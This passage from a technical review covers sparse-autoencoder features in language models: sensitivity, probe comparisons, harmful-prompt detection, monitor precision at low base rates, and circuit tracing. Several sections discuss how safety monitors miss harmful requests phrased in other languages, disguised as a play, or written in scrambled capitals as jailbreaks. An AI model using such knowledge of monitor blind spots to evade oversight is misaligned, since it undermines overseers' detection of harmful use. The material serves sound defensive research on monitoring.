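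Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size among smaller dictionaries of seven designs, including Matryoshka. Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity.

The true figures for a monitor are probably worse. Tian and colleagues had to exclude features with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, as well as features that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. Of 10,000 features they sampled from the largest dictionary, 2,061 remained. The new passages were also very similar to the old ones, whereas a harmful request in another language, or one disguised as a scene in a play, may look nothing like the feature's known examples.

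### Sensitivity and the number of active features

In a TopK dictionary, a feature can become inactive simply because other features outrank it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens when the wording of a text changes but its meaning doesn't. They trained GPT-2 dictionaries at every combination of three widths and three values of k, the number of features that TopK keeps. These are the average sensitivities of features that were active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which the researchers call rare:

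| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Reconstruction improved as k rose, so someone choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error would have picked the ones whose rare features were least reliable.

Huang and colleagues explain the decline by a feature's margin, the difference between its score and the lowest score in the top k. With a larger k, more features score close to the cutoff and the margins shrink. In one case, the dictionary kept 128 features, and a paraphrase moved the feature ranked 128th down to 155th, making it inactive. Features with the smallest margins dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those with the largest.

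Their remedy is an extra term in the training loss that uses pairs of texts with the same meaning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rank} = \lambda\; E_{i \in S(x)}\big[\,\gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\,\big]_+$$

S(x) is the set of features active on the original text, a is a feature's score on the paraphrase x′, and B is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. The loss is positive when a feature in S(x) scores less than γ above B. The method raised the sensitivity of rare GPT-2 features from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts not used to tune it, and left reconstruction almost unchanged. The gain was under two points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and sensitivity fell slightly on Gemma-2-9B.

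These results conflict with Tian's, in which sensitivity fell with width and rose with L0. The experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Huang's rare features were much more common than many of those in Tian's sample, and Huang's team averaged activations across each text's tokens before applying the dictionary, whereas a monitor normally reads each token separately. Lowering L0 because of the GPT-2 result would be unwise, since *Sparse but Wrong* gives evidence that a low L0 produces mixed features. A team can more easily measure its own feature's recall than settle which trend applies.

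### Testing a feature without a label

A low label score can mean that the feature is hard to interpret or that the explainer wrote a bad label. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this ambiguity with an odd-one-out test. An evaluator sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't, so random guesses would be right 20% of the time.

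The researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from dictionaries for SmolLM2 135M, a very small model, and averaged 64%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model can do most of this scoring. A version that needs less compute uses a small embedding model to check whether activating passages are more similar to one another than to other text. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human scores.

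Accuracy was higher for strong activations. Humans averaged 78% on passages from the top tenth of a feature's activations, and accuracy could be up to 20 points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest. In a variation on the test, all five passages activated the feature, four from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. If a feature meant the same thing whenever it was active, the result should have been close to chance, which is 20%. A label based on the strongest passages may therefore be wrong for weak activations, and a monitor that raises an alarm at any positive coefficient will raise alarms for those too. A higher threshold removes many of these alarms but also misses some real cases.

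Like label scoring, the odd-one-out test mainly measures precision. The fifth passage comes from text that activates other features, so it will rarely be one where the feature missed the concept.

### Whether the most active features are the least clear

An average over features gives each one equal weight, even though some are active far more often or more strongly than others. As an extreme example, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a hypothetical dictionary with a huge number of easily labelled features for specific word pairs and a few uninterpretable features that account for all the reconstruction. Its average label score would be excellent. They recommend also weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

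Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, looked for this problem in more than 600 dictionaries. They define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total of all coefficients,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{c_i(x)}{\sum_j c_j(x)}$$

and average this over inputs. The ten most frequently active features typically accounted for 7.8% of the total, in dictionaries with thousands of features.

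Zhang and Wang also changed the scoring. Suppose a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but is active on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither, so a scorer given a label that mentions only Socrates can get a perfect score by predicting that the feature is always inactive. Their method, DAME, instead gives the scorer the label and three passages in which the feature has a low, medium and high coefficient. The scorer has to rank the passages by coefficient, and random guessing succeeds one time in six.

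The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8% on this test, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was largest for BatchTopK (5.9 points) and TopK (5.1 points), and was not significant for Gated or JumpReLU dictionaries. Zhang and Wang interpret the result as hidden polysemanticity in the features that contribute most to the model's computation. The ranking test doesn't fully support that reading, because a feature for a single concept will also score badly if the size of its coefficient is hard to predict, and a large share of the coefficients doesn't guarantee a large effect on the model's output. Zhang and Wang have more direct evidence from artificial data with known concepts, where dominant features were also less likely to be active on only one concept. The effect seems real but too small to justify rejecting a dominant feature without testing it.

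They also found that dominant features had more near-duplicates, defined as features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Such features aren't always active together. In one Pythia-160M dictionary, a feature for "the" and a feature for possessives such as "whose" had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its next-token scores. But in a sample where they were active 316 and 57 times, they coincided only seven times. Across the dictionaries, about a fifth of pairs with similar decoder directions were active in largely separate places. So if a chosen feature misses many cases, a team can look for the missing ones among the features with similar decoder directions.

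### Features compared with ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison between features and simpler detectors. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a tweet is happy, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, they recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token of each text and trained classifiers on them.

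The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average coefficients differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were logistic regression (the standard linear probe) and four other common methods, all trained on the raw activations. The team scored every classifier by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

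Trying many SAE probes and reporting only the best test result gives SAEs an unfair advantage. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score on each task, as a practitioner would, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the candidates improved the test result. Where the validation data was unreliable, they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

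| Condition | What the team varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight fall in average AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped at random | No average improvement over logistic regression |
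| Shifted data | New languages, altered names and harder examples in eight tasks | Generally worse than logistic regression |

The SAE was unlikely to have an advantage in the standard condition. It computes its coefficients from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and a linear probe with enough examples can find the best direction. The researchers had hoped that human-readable features would help in the harder conditions by keeping the classifier from relying on accidental patterns.

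One task, in which a feature's label was accurate only for English text, partly explains the failure on shifted data. The feature was labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64. The team then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

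Some labels were wrong. One feature detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its label described the names of researchers and scientific authors, so a search of the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

The comparison also depends on how the classifiers combine tokens. Researchers at Anthropic earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest coefficient anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced a version of this on 60 tasks, where the SAE's share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token, and when the team added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE's share fell to 8.7%.

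Better dictionaries could change several of these results, but there was little sign of this at the time. Across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025 Smith and colleagues reported a similar test on detecting prompts that ask for something harmful, a task that matters directly for safety. They expected features to do well on unfamiliar data, reasoning that a probe built from a few meaningful features would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns than one that used the whole activation.

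The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The team added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model comply with a harmful request, to some of the prompts. They also turned harmful prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking the model to count the words in a harmful request. The out-of-distribution test used different datasets, new jailbreaks and new harmless transformations, such as asking the model to put the text in capital letters. The training set had 4,046 examples and the out-of-distribution test had 3,850.

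A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single features did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Combining about 20 features was enough to fit the training set and gave good results on familiar data, but the combination still did worse than the probe on unfamiliar data. The team had predicted the opposite pattern.

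To test whether the dictionary had been trained on too little chat, the team continued its training on conversations, which closed about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on the familiar test set and 0.048 on the unfamiliar one. With the chat-trained dictionary, the drop on the unfamiliar set was 0.039. The reconstruction error therefore contained some of the information that helped the probe generalise.

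Smith and colleagues concluded that SAE features were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon, and made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They kept the method for exploring data and debugging. They also based the decision on other groups' negative results, including work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

This one test isn't enough to support that conclusion. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the task, which left almost no room for an SAE to do better. The team also doesn't know why the features failed. The dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or "harmful intent" may be a loose category that the model doesn't represent as a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single feature for it. Either way, the linear probe was the better option for someone building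 a monitor, because it performed better and used much less compute.

### What happens when harmful prompts are rare

An AUC, or accuracy on a balanced test set, can make a detector look far better than it will be in use. Consider a feature that is active on 80% of harmful prompts and 1% of others. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 99% of its alarms are correct. Now suppose that one real prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful and cause 80 alarms, while the other 99,900 cause 999. The precision is

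$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.001}{0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.074$$

so about 93% of the alarms are false. Better recall hardly helps, as the table shows for the same rate of harmful prompts:

| Harmful prompts that raise an alarm | Other prompts that raise an alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 7% |
| 100% | 1% | 9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 44% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 29% |

The last row could result from raising the feature's threshold. The detector then finds half as many harmful prompts as before, but its precision is four times as high.

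A precision of 7% can be acceptable if an alarm only sends the prompt to a stronger classifier, but not if it suspends someone's account. The stronger classifier would check 1,079 prompts instead of 100,000. It would never see the 20 harmful prompts that raised no alarm, so the first stage needs high recall above all.

Establishing a low false-alarm rate also takes many examples. If a feature stays inactive on 1,000 harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. These prompts should resemble the ones the monitor will run on.

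### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept these negative results but argue that they concern the wrong use of sparse autoencoders. In a detection task, the user already knows the concept and can collect examples of it, so a linear probe or a well-written prompt to a language model is usually enough. Discovery tasks involve finding a concept the user doesn't yet know. For example, a newspaper might want to know what makes readers click on a headline, or an auditor might want to know which undesirable behaviors a model has.

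Their main evidence is hypothesis generation, which *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes in three steps:

1. Convert each document into SAE coefficients.
2. Use a statistical model to select the features that best predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model compare documents that strongly activate each selected feature with documents that don't activate it, and describe the difference.

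The second step works with any statistical model, so a researcher can also control for known influences and look only for what those influences don't explain.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to headlines and to speeches in the US Congress. Peng and colleagues report that the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or prompting a language model, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Selecting features directly from the text embeddings, without an SAE, also did worse than the method.

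By the same argument, a flawed feature does less damage when it is used to suggest hypotheses than when it is used as a detector. Suppose a feature for "protests" is active on only half of the headlines about protests. It would miss the other half as a detector, but it could still suggest that protests might affect clicks. A researcher could then test that idea without the feature by labeling the headlines for protests directly. A hypothesis based on a wrong feature label would normally fail this test.

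This protection doesn't cover concepts missing from the dictionary, because the output would give no sign of them. Among thousands of features, some will predict the outcome by luck, so a researcher who selects the best ones needs to test them on new documents. The evidence for the advantage comes largely from researchers who developed the method, since several of the position paper's authors also worked on hypothesis generation with SAEs.

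Other groups have also found features useful for discovery. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used them to suggest how chat models' responses differ. One suggested difference was in offering further help, often in the last line of a response, and the measured gap between models was 46 points. Smith and colleagues used features to find a fault in their own data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training their probes, so the SAE contributed to the success of the near-perfect linear probe.

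Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with an SAE but could repeat them without one. In a set of human and AI-written texts, a feature for punctuation separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. The team then ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it was also most active on punctuation. In a well-known collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, both a feature and a linear probe pointed to mislabeled sentences. The SAE still has the advantage of separating several patterns that a probe combines in one direction.

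Discovery and detection can overlap. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses features to find linguistic cues of AI-written text and then builds classifiers from them. People can see which cues led to a classifier's decision, which may justify some loss of accuracy if someone has to explain that decision to a student accused of cheating. The full-stop example shows why the classifier's builders would need to check that the cues are not accidents of the dataset.

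### Checks before a feature becomes a detector

A feature with a promising label should pass these checks before anyone relies on its alarms:

1. Define the concept and collect labelled examples without looking at the feature's own passages. Include paraphrases, other languages and disguised cases, along with harmless texts that use the same words. Examples that imitate the feature's strongest passages will make its recall look too high.

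2. Read passages at several levels of the coefficient, including the lowest. If the weak activations have a different meaning, set a threshold that excludes them. Choose it on one part of the examples and keep the rest for the later checks.

3. Measure recall at that threshold and read the misses. If they share particular words or one language, look for other features that are active on them and test the features as a group. The sample needs to be reasonably large, because finding 80 out of 100 cases is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

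4. Count false alarms on several thousand ordinary prompts from the system the monitor will watch. Then calculate precision at the rate of harmful prompts the team expects, and again at a tenth of that rate, since nobody knows the true rate in advance.

5. Train a linear probe on the same examples, with the same access to all the tokens, and compare the two on data from a source that neither the threshold nor the probe has used. If the probe is better, make it the detector. The feature can still help the team find out which accidental patterns in the training data the probe may have learned.

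## Tracing a computation through features

A detector needs only one good feature, but circuit tracing needs many because it tries to explain how a model got from a prompt to an answer. That means identifying which features made others active and which of those made the answer more likely. Errors can come from any of the features, from the links between them, or from the part of the activation that no feature captures.

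### Building a sparse feature circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced circuits through SAE features in Pythia-70M. Their main example is subject-verb agreement. After "The teacher" the model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". The metric m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They build the circuit in five steps:

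1. Train an SAE on every attention output, every MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. Write each activation as its reconstruction plus the reconstruction error, x = x̂ + ε. This doesn't change the model's output, but it makes every coefficient and every error vector a separate node in the computation.
2. Run the model on both sentences and record the value of every node.
3. Estimate each node's indirect effect, which is how much m would change on "The teacher" if that node alone took its value from "The teachers".
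4. Average the effects over many sentence pairs and keep the nodes whose effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold.
5. Estimate in a similar way how much of one node's effect on m passes through another, and keep the strongest links.

Measuring an indirect effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node. Marks and colleagues therefore start from a linear approximation,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{teachers}} - a_{\text{teacher}})$$

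which needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes together. It underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used gradients from ten points between the two values instead of one.

A feature node is a single number with a direction that someone can try to label, whereas an error node is a vector of 512 numbers in this model, which nobody can label.

### Faithfulness and the role of the errors

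To test a circuit C, the experimenters set every node outside it to its average value and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives. Faithfulness is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m(M) is the full model's average score and m(∅) is the score with every node at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model. They also compute the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, which should be 0 if the circuit contains all that matters.

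On average over four kinds of sentence, a feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's behaviour, whereas a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. But the feature circuits include error nodes, which represent the part of the activations that the SAEs miss. Although the SAEs missed only roughly 1–15% of the variance, removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could do. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

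In the opposite test, removing a few nodes from the circuit destroyed the model's performance on the task, even with all the errors left in place. The features were therefore necessary but not sufficient for the behaviour.

The circuit that people read explained much less. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand. These nodes suggest a sensible algorithm in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause that follows it, and attention then moves the information about the subject to the end of the clause, where the model chooses the verb. The faithfulness of this circuit was 0.21, so it left about four fifths of the behaviour unexplained.

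The team also ran the method without choosing the behaviours in advance, and produced circuits for thousands of groups of similar predictions. One group contained cases where the next word is "to". Its circuit had two mechanisms, one for phrases like "excited to" and one for phrases like "asked us to". The researchers say that evaluating such circuits is an open problem, that much of their own evaluation is qualitative, and that whatever the SAEs don't capture remains uninterpretable.

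### SHIFT and its dependence on labels

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier, with a method they call SHIFT. As in SAEBench's SCR test, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They then traced a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's accuracy. A person looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it made more likely, and judged whether it was relevant to profession. The team zeroed the 55 features judged irrelevant and kept the rest, including one for "nurse" and "RN". One of the zeroed features responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née".

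The table gives accuracy in percent on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The ideal accuracy for gender is 50, because the classifier's output should carry no information about gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
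| 55 features removed using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

As a check on the labels, the fourth row shows the result of removing the 55 features with the largest measured effect on gender accuracy. Selecting features this way requires the balanced data that SHIFT is meant to do without. Selection by human judgement did equally well on average and better on the worst group, so the labels were good enough for this task.

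Gender was an easy case for labels because it shows up in pronouns and first names, which anyone can recognise in a list of texts. A subtler shortcut, such as a difference in how two hospitals format their records, could be represented by a feature that looks relevant or by one that seems meaningless. Absorption could also leave a gap. If a feature for women's names doesn't activate on "Mary" because "Mary" has its own feature, removing the general feature doesn't affect that name unless the "Mary" feature is also in the circuit. A person also can't judge the error nodes at all.

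A user without balanced data would not see any of these failures. Retraining is also risky because it fits the classifier to data in which gender still predicts the answer perfectly. It happened to help here, but the classifier could have learned again to use any gender information that survived the removal. The user should collect at least a few dozen examples that break the suspected link, such as male nurses, even if there are too few to train on.

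### Building an attribution graph

Indirect effects estimated from gradients have to pass through the MLP blocks, whose response changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that with transcoders in place of the blocks, the direct contribution of an earlier feature s to the score of a later feature t on the same token is simply

$$c_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where c is the coefficient, d the decoder direction and e the encoder row. Only the coefficient depends on the prompt.

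Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to whole prompts at Anthropic. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and built each graph as follows:

1. **Train a cross-layer transcoder.** Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.
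2. **Form the replacement model.** This is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's reconstruction. As mentioned earlier, its most likely next token matches the original's only about half the time. That test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.
3. **Correct it for one prompt.** The researchers add each reconstruction error back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from the others, and the normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The result, the local replacement model, reproduces every activation and output exactly on that prompt.
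4. **Compute the edges.** With those quantities frozen, each feature's score is a linear function of the earlier features' coefficients. The edge from s to t has weight c_s w_st, where w_st adds up every path from the decoder directions of s to the encoder row of t, including paths through attention. Error nodes and the prompt's token embeddings have outgoing edges too. A feature's incoming edges add up to its score.
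5. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. **Label and group.** They label the remaining features and combine those that play similar roles into "supernodes" by hand.

Pruning has to count indirect influence as well as direct edges. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, which gives a matrix N. The influence of one node on another along paths of every length is then

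$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

In one example, the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the pruned graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote their first letters, which feed into features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

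### How much of a graph comes from errors

The local replacement model matches the original model exactly because error nodes supply whatever the features miss, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the computation. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the explanation depends on the error nodes.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, with more weight on influential nodes, so nodes that are only partly explained still count. It is unrelated to the completeness test of Marks and colleagues, which removes the circuit and examines what remains.

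The completeness and replacement scores diverge as chains get longer. Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from errors. The completeness score is 0.80 for a chain of any length, while the replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 for two links and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 for four.

On one example prompt, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, meaning that about 39% of the influence on the output started in an error node. With ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Cross-layer features also tend to shorten the paths, since one feature can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 links long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

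Pruning lowers the scores again, because the removed nodes then count as errors. These are the results for one acronym prompt:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Published diagrams usually leave out even more than the underlying graphs. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the diagrams because they omit parts that are necessary but dull. Readers should look for the underlying graph's scores before relying heavily on a diagram.

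An error node has no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. In one case, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use attribution graphs on jailbreaks, since attackers often write in ways that don't appear in the dictionary's training data.

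### What the graphs leave out

The most serious failure that Ameisen and colleagues report is that their graphs don't explain attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found many prompts for which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

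Graphs also show only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why it invents an answer about an unfamiliar person requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but they won't appear in the graph unless someone already suspects they matter and adds them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

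Feature splitting makes it harder to generalise from a graph of one prompt to others. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so labelling any one feature "say 'during'" overstates what it covers. Grouping features into supernodes hides the problem on a single prompt, but different features in the group may be active on another.

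The researchers mislabeled a feature even in arithmetic, where they could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had looked at ordinary text examples and concluded that the feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect more mistakes with concepts such as refusal, where they have no complete set of cases to check.

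The replacement may also compute its answer differently from the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers. The graph from cross-layer transcoders compressed this into a few early features. If the features do reinforce each other in the original model, the simpler cross-layer graph is less accurate.

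The researchers tested how closely the local replacement model matched the original by disturbing both in the same way and comparing the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. In a second, more favourable test across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which nearby features matter, but they poorly estimate the size of an effect many layers later.

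### What happens at the TopK cutoff

A graph of active features has another weakness when the dictionary uses TopK. The graph predicts how the scores of active features will change but assumes that the same features will stay active, as *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) points out.

A small change in scores can change which features are active. In an invented example, only the two highest-scoring features are active (k = 2). Three features have scores of 1.00, 0.62 and 0.60, so the first two are active. If an intervention at an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.03 and leaves the others unchanged, the third feature becomes active in place of the second.

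| Feature | Score before | Score after | Coefficient before | Coefficient after | Graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The second feature drops out and the third takes its place. The graph predicts a change of 0.03 in one coefficient, but one coefficient actually falls by 0.62 and another rises by 0.60, a change of length √(0.62² + 0.60²) = 0.86. Li divides the length of the prediction's error by the length of the true change. Here that gives 0.84/0.86, or about 0.98, which is hardly better than the score of 1 for predicting no change.

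Li measured how common this is in public TopK dictionaries for neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M by setting one active feature in the earlier layer to zero and recomputing the later layer. The later layer's set of active features changed in 74–89% of cases, depending on the pair of dictionaries. When it changed, the features that entered or left accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in the coefficients.

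Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including inactive features, and then applies TopK again. In the example, this gives exactly the right answer. On the dictionaries for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, it cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121.

The size of this problem depends on the selection rule and on the intervention. With a pair of ReLU dictionaries, the type of SAE that Marks and colleagues used, the standard prediction had a median error of 0.075, because a ReLU coefficient doesn't jump when it reaches or leaves zero. Anthropic's transcoders use JumpReLU, in which a coefficient does jump at its threshold but features don't compete for a fixed number of places. Li didn't test that rule, so the 0.739 figure shouldn't be applied to Anthropic's graphs. Reducing a feature by a tenth instead of removing it changed the TopK selection in only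 19–25% of cases, and the standard prediction was then nearly right.

The margin graph is less useful for finding out what a particular intervention does to the coefficients, because rerunning the model is faster and gives exact values. Rerunning the model for 48 interventions took 2.9 milliseconds on an A100 GPU, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds. The margin graph was also less accurate than the standard prediction when Li removed all 16 active features at once from the layer 3 dictionary, with an error of 0.67 against 0.63.

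### Better coefficients, worse predictions of the output

Li then tested whether the more accurate coefficients also predict the model's behaviour better. They don't, at least on the one task in the test, subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Li put each graph's predicted coefficients into layer 4, left the reconstruction error as it had been before the intervention, and ran the rest of the model. The outcome was the change in the model's preference for the correct verb form. Over 4,893 interventions, these were the average errors:

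| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

So the margin graph, which was much better at predicting the features, did worse than assuming that the intervention had no effect.

In the invented example, the activation barely moved, because one score fell by just 0.03. But if the second and third features have perpendicular directions, swapping them moves the reconstruction by 0.86. The activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the reconstruction error, so the error must have moved almost as much in the opposite direction. Combining the new coefficients with the old error therefore gives the model a large change in the activation that never happened. In the real dictionaries, the features that entered or left produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the activation.

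This is a more basic problem than the inaccuracy of the standard graph. Much of what looks like one feature replacing another is the dictionary describing nearly the same activation in a different way. A claim that an intervention "switched on" a feature can be true of the dictionary but almost irrelevant to the model, and only the graph's error nodes would reveal this. Two-step predictions have the same problem. When Li passed predicted coefficient changes through a middle dictionary and on to a third layer, the error was at least 0.88, compared with 0.05 when the activation itself was followed through both layers.

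### Comparing graphs from different seeds

Since many features don't reappear after retraining, two seeds can give graphs with few nodes in common even if both describe the same computation. Li tested how much of one graph can be recovered from another, using six pairs of dictionaries trained on Pythia-70M from different seeds. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared size of the original graph, so 1 is a perfect recovery and 0 is no better than an empty graph.

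Matching each feature to at most one feature in the other dictionary recovered only 0.22 of the full graph, while writing each direction as a combination of several from the other dictionary recovered 0.57. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the two dictionaries dividing the same directions differently.

A graph for a real prompt, however, contains only active features. The combinations recovered the part of the first graph that involves its active features with a score of 0.85 when Li let them use every feature of the second dictionary. The score fell to 0.47 when Li limited them to the second dictionary's active features. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random 10%. The loss was almost as large for two runs with the same starting point but a different order of training data, so fixing the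 seed doesn't solve the problem.

Counting shared nodes underestimates how much graphs from different seeds agree. A team comparing these graphs should also record the features just below the cutoff and compare combinations of features. A conclusion that depends on one particular feature being in the graph, rather than on the directions it shares with its neighbours, needs separate evidence from new seeds.

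### What a graph supports and how to confirm it

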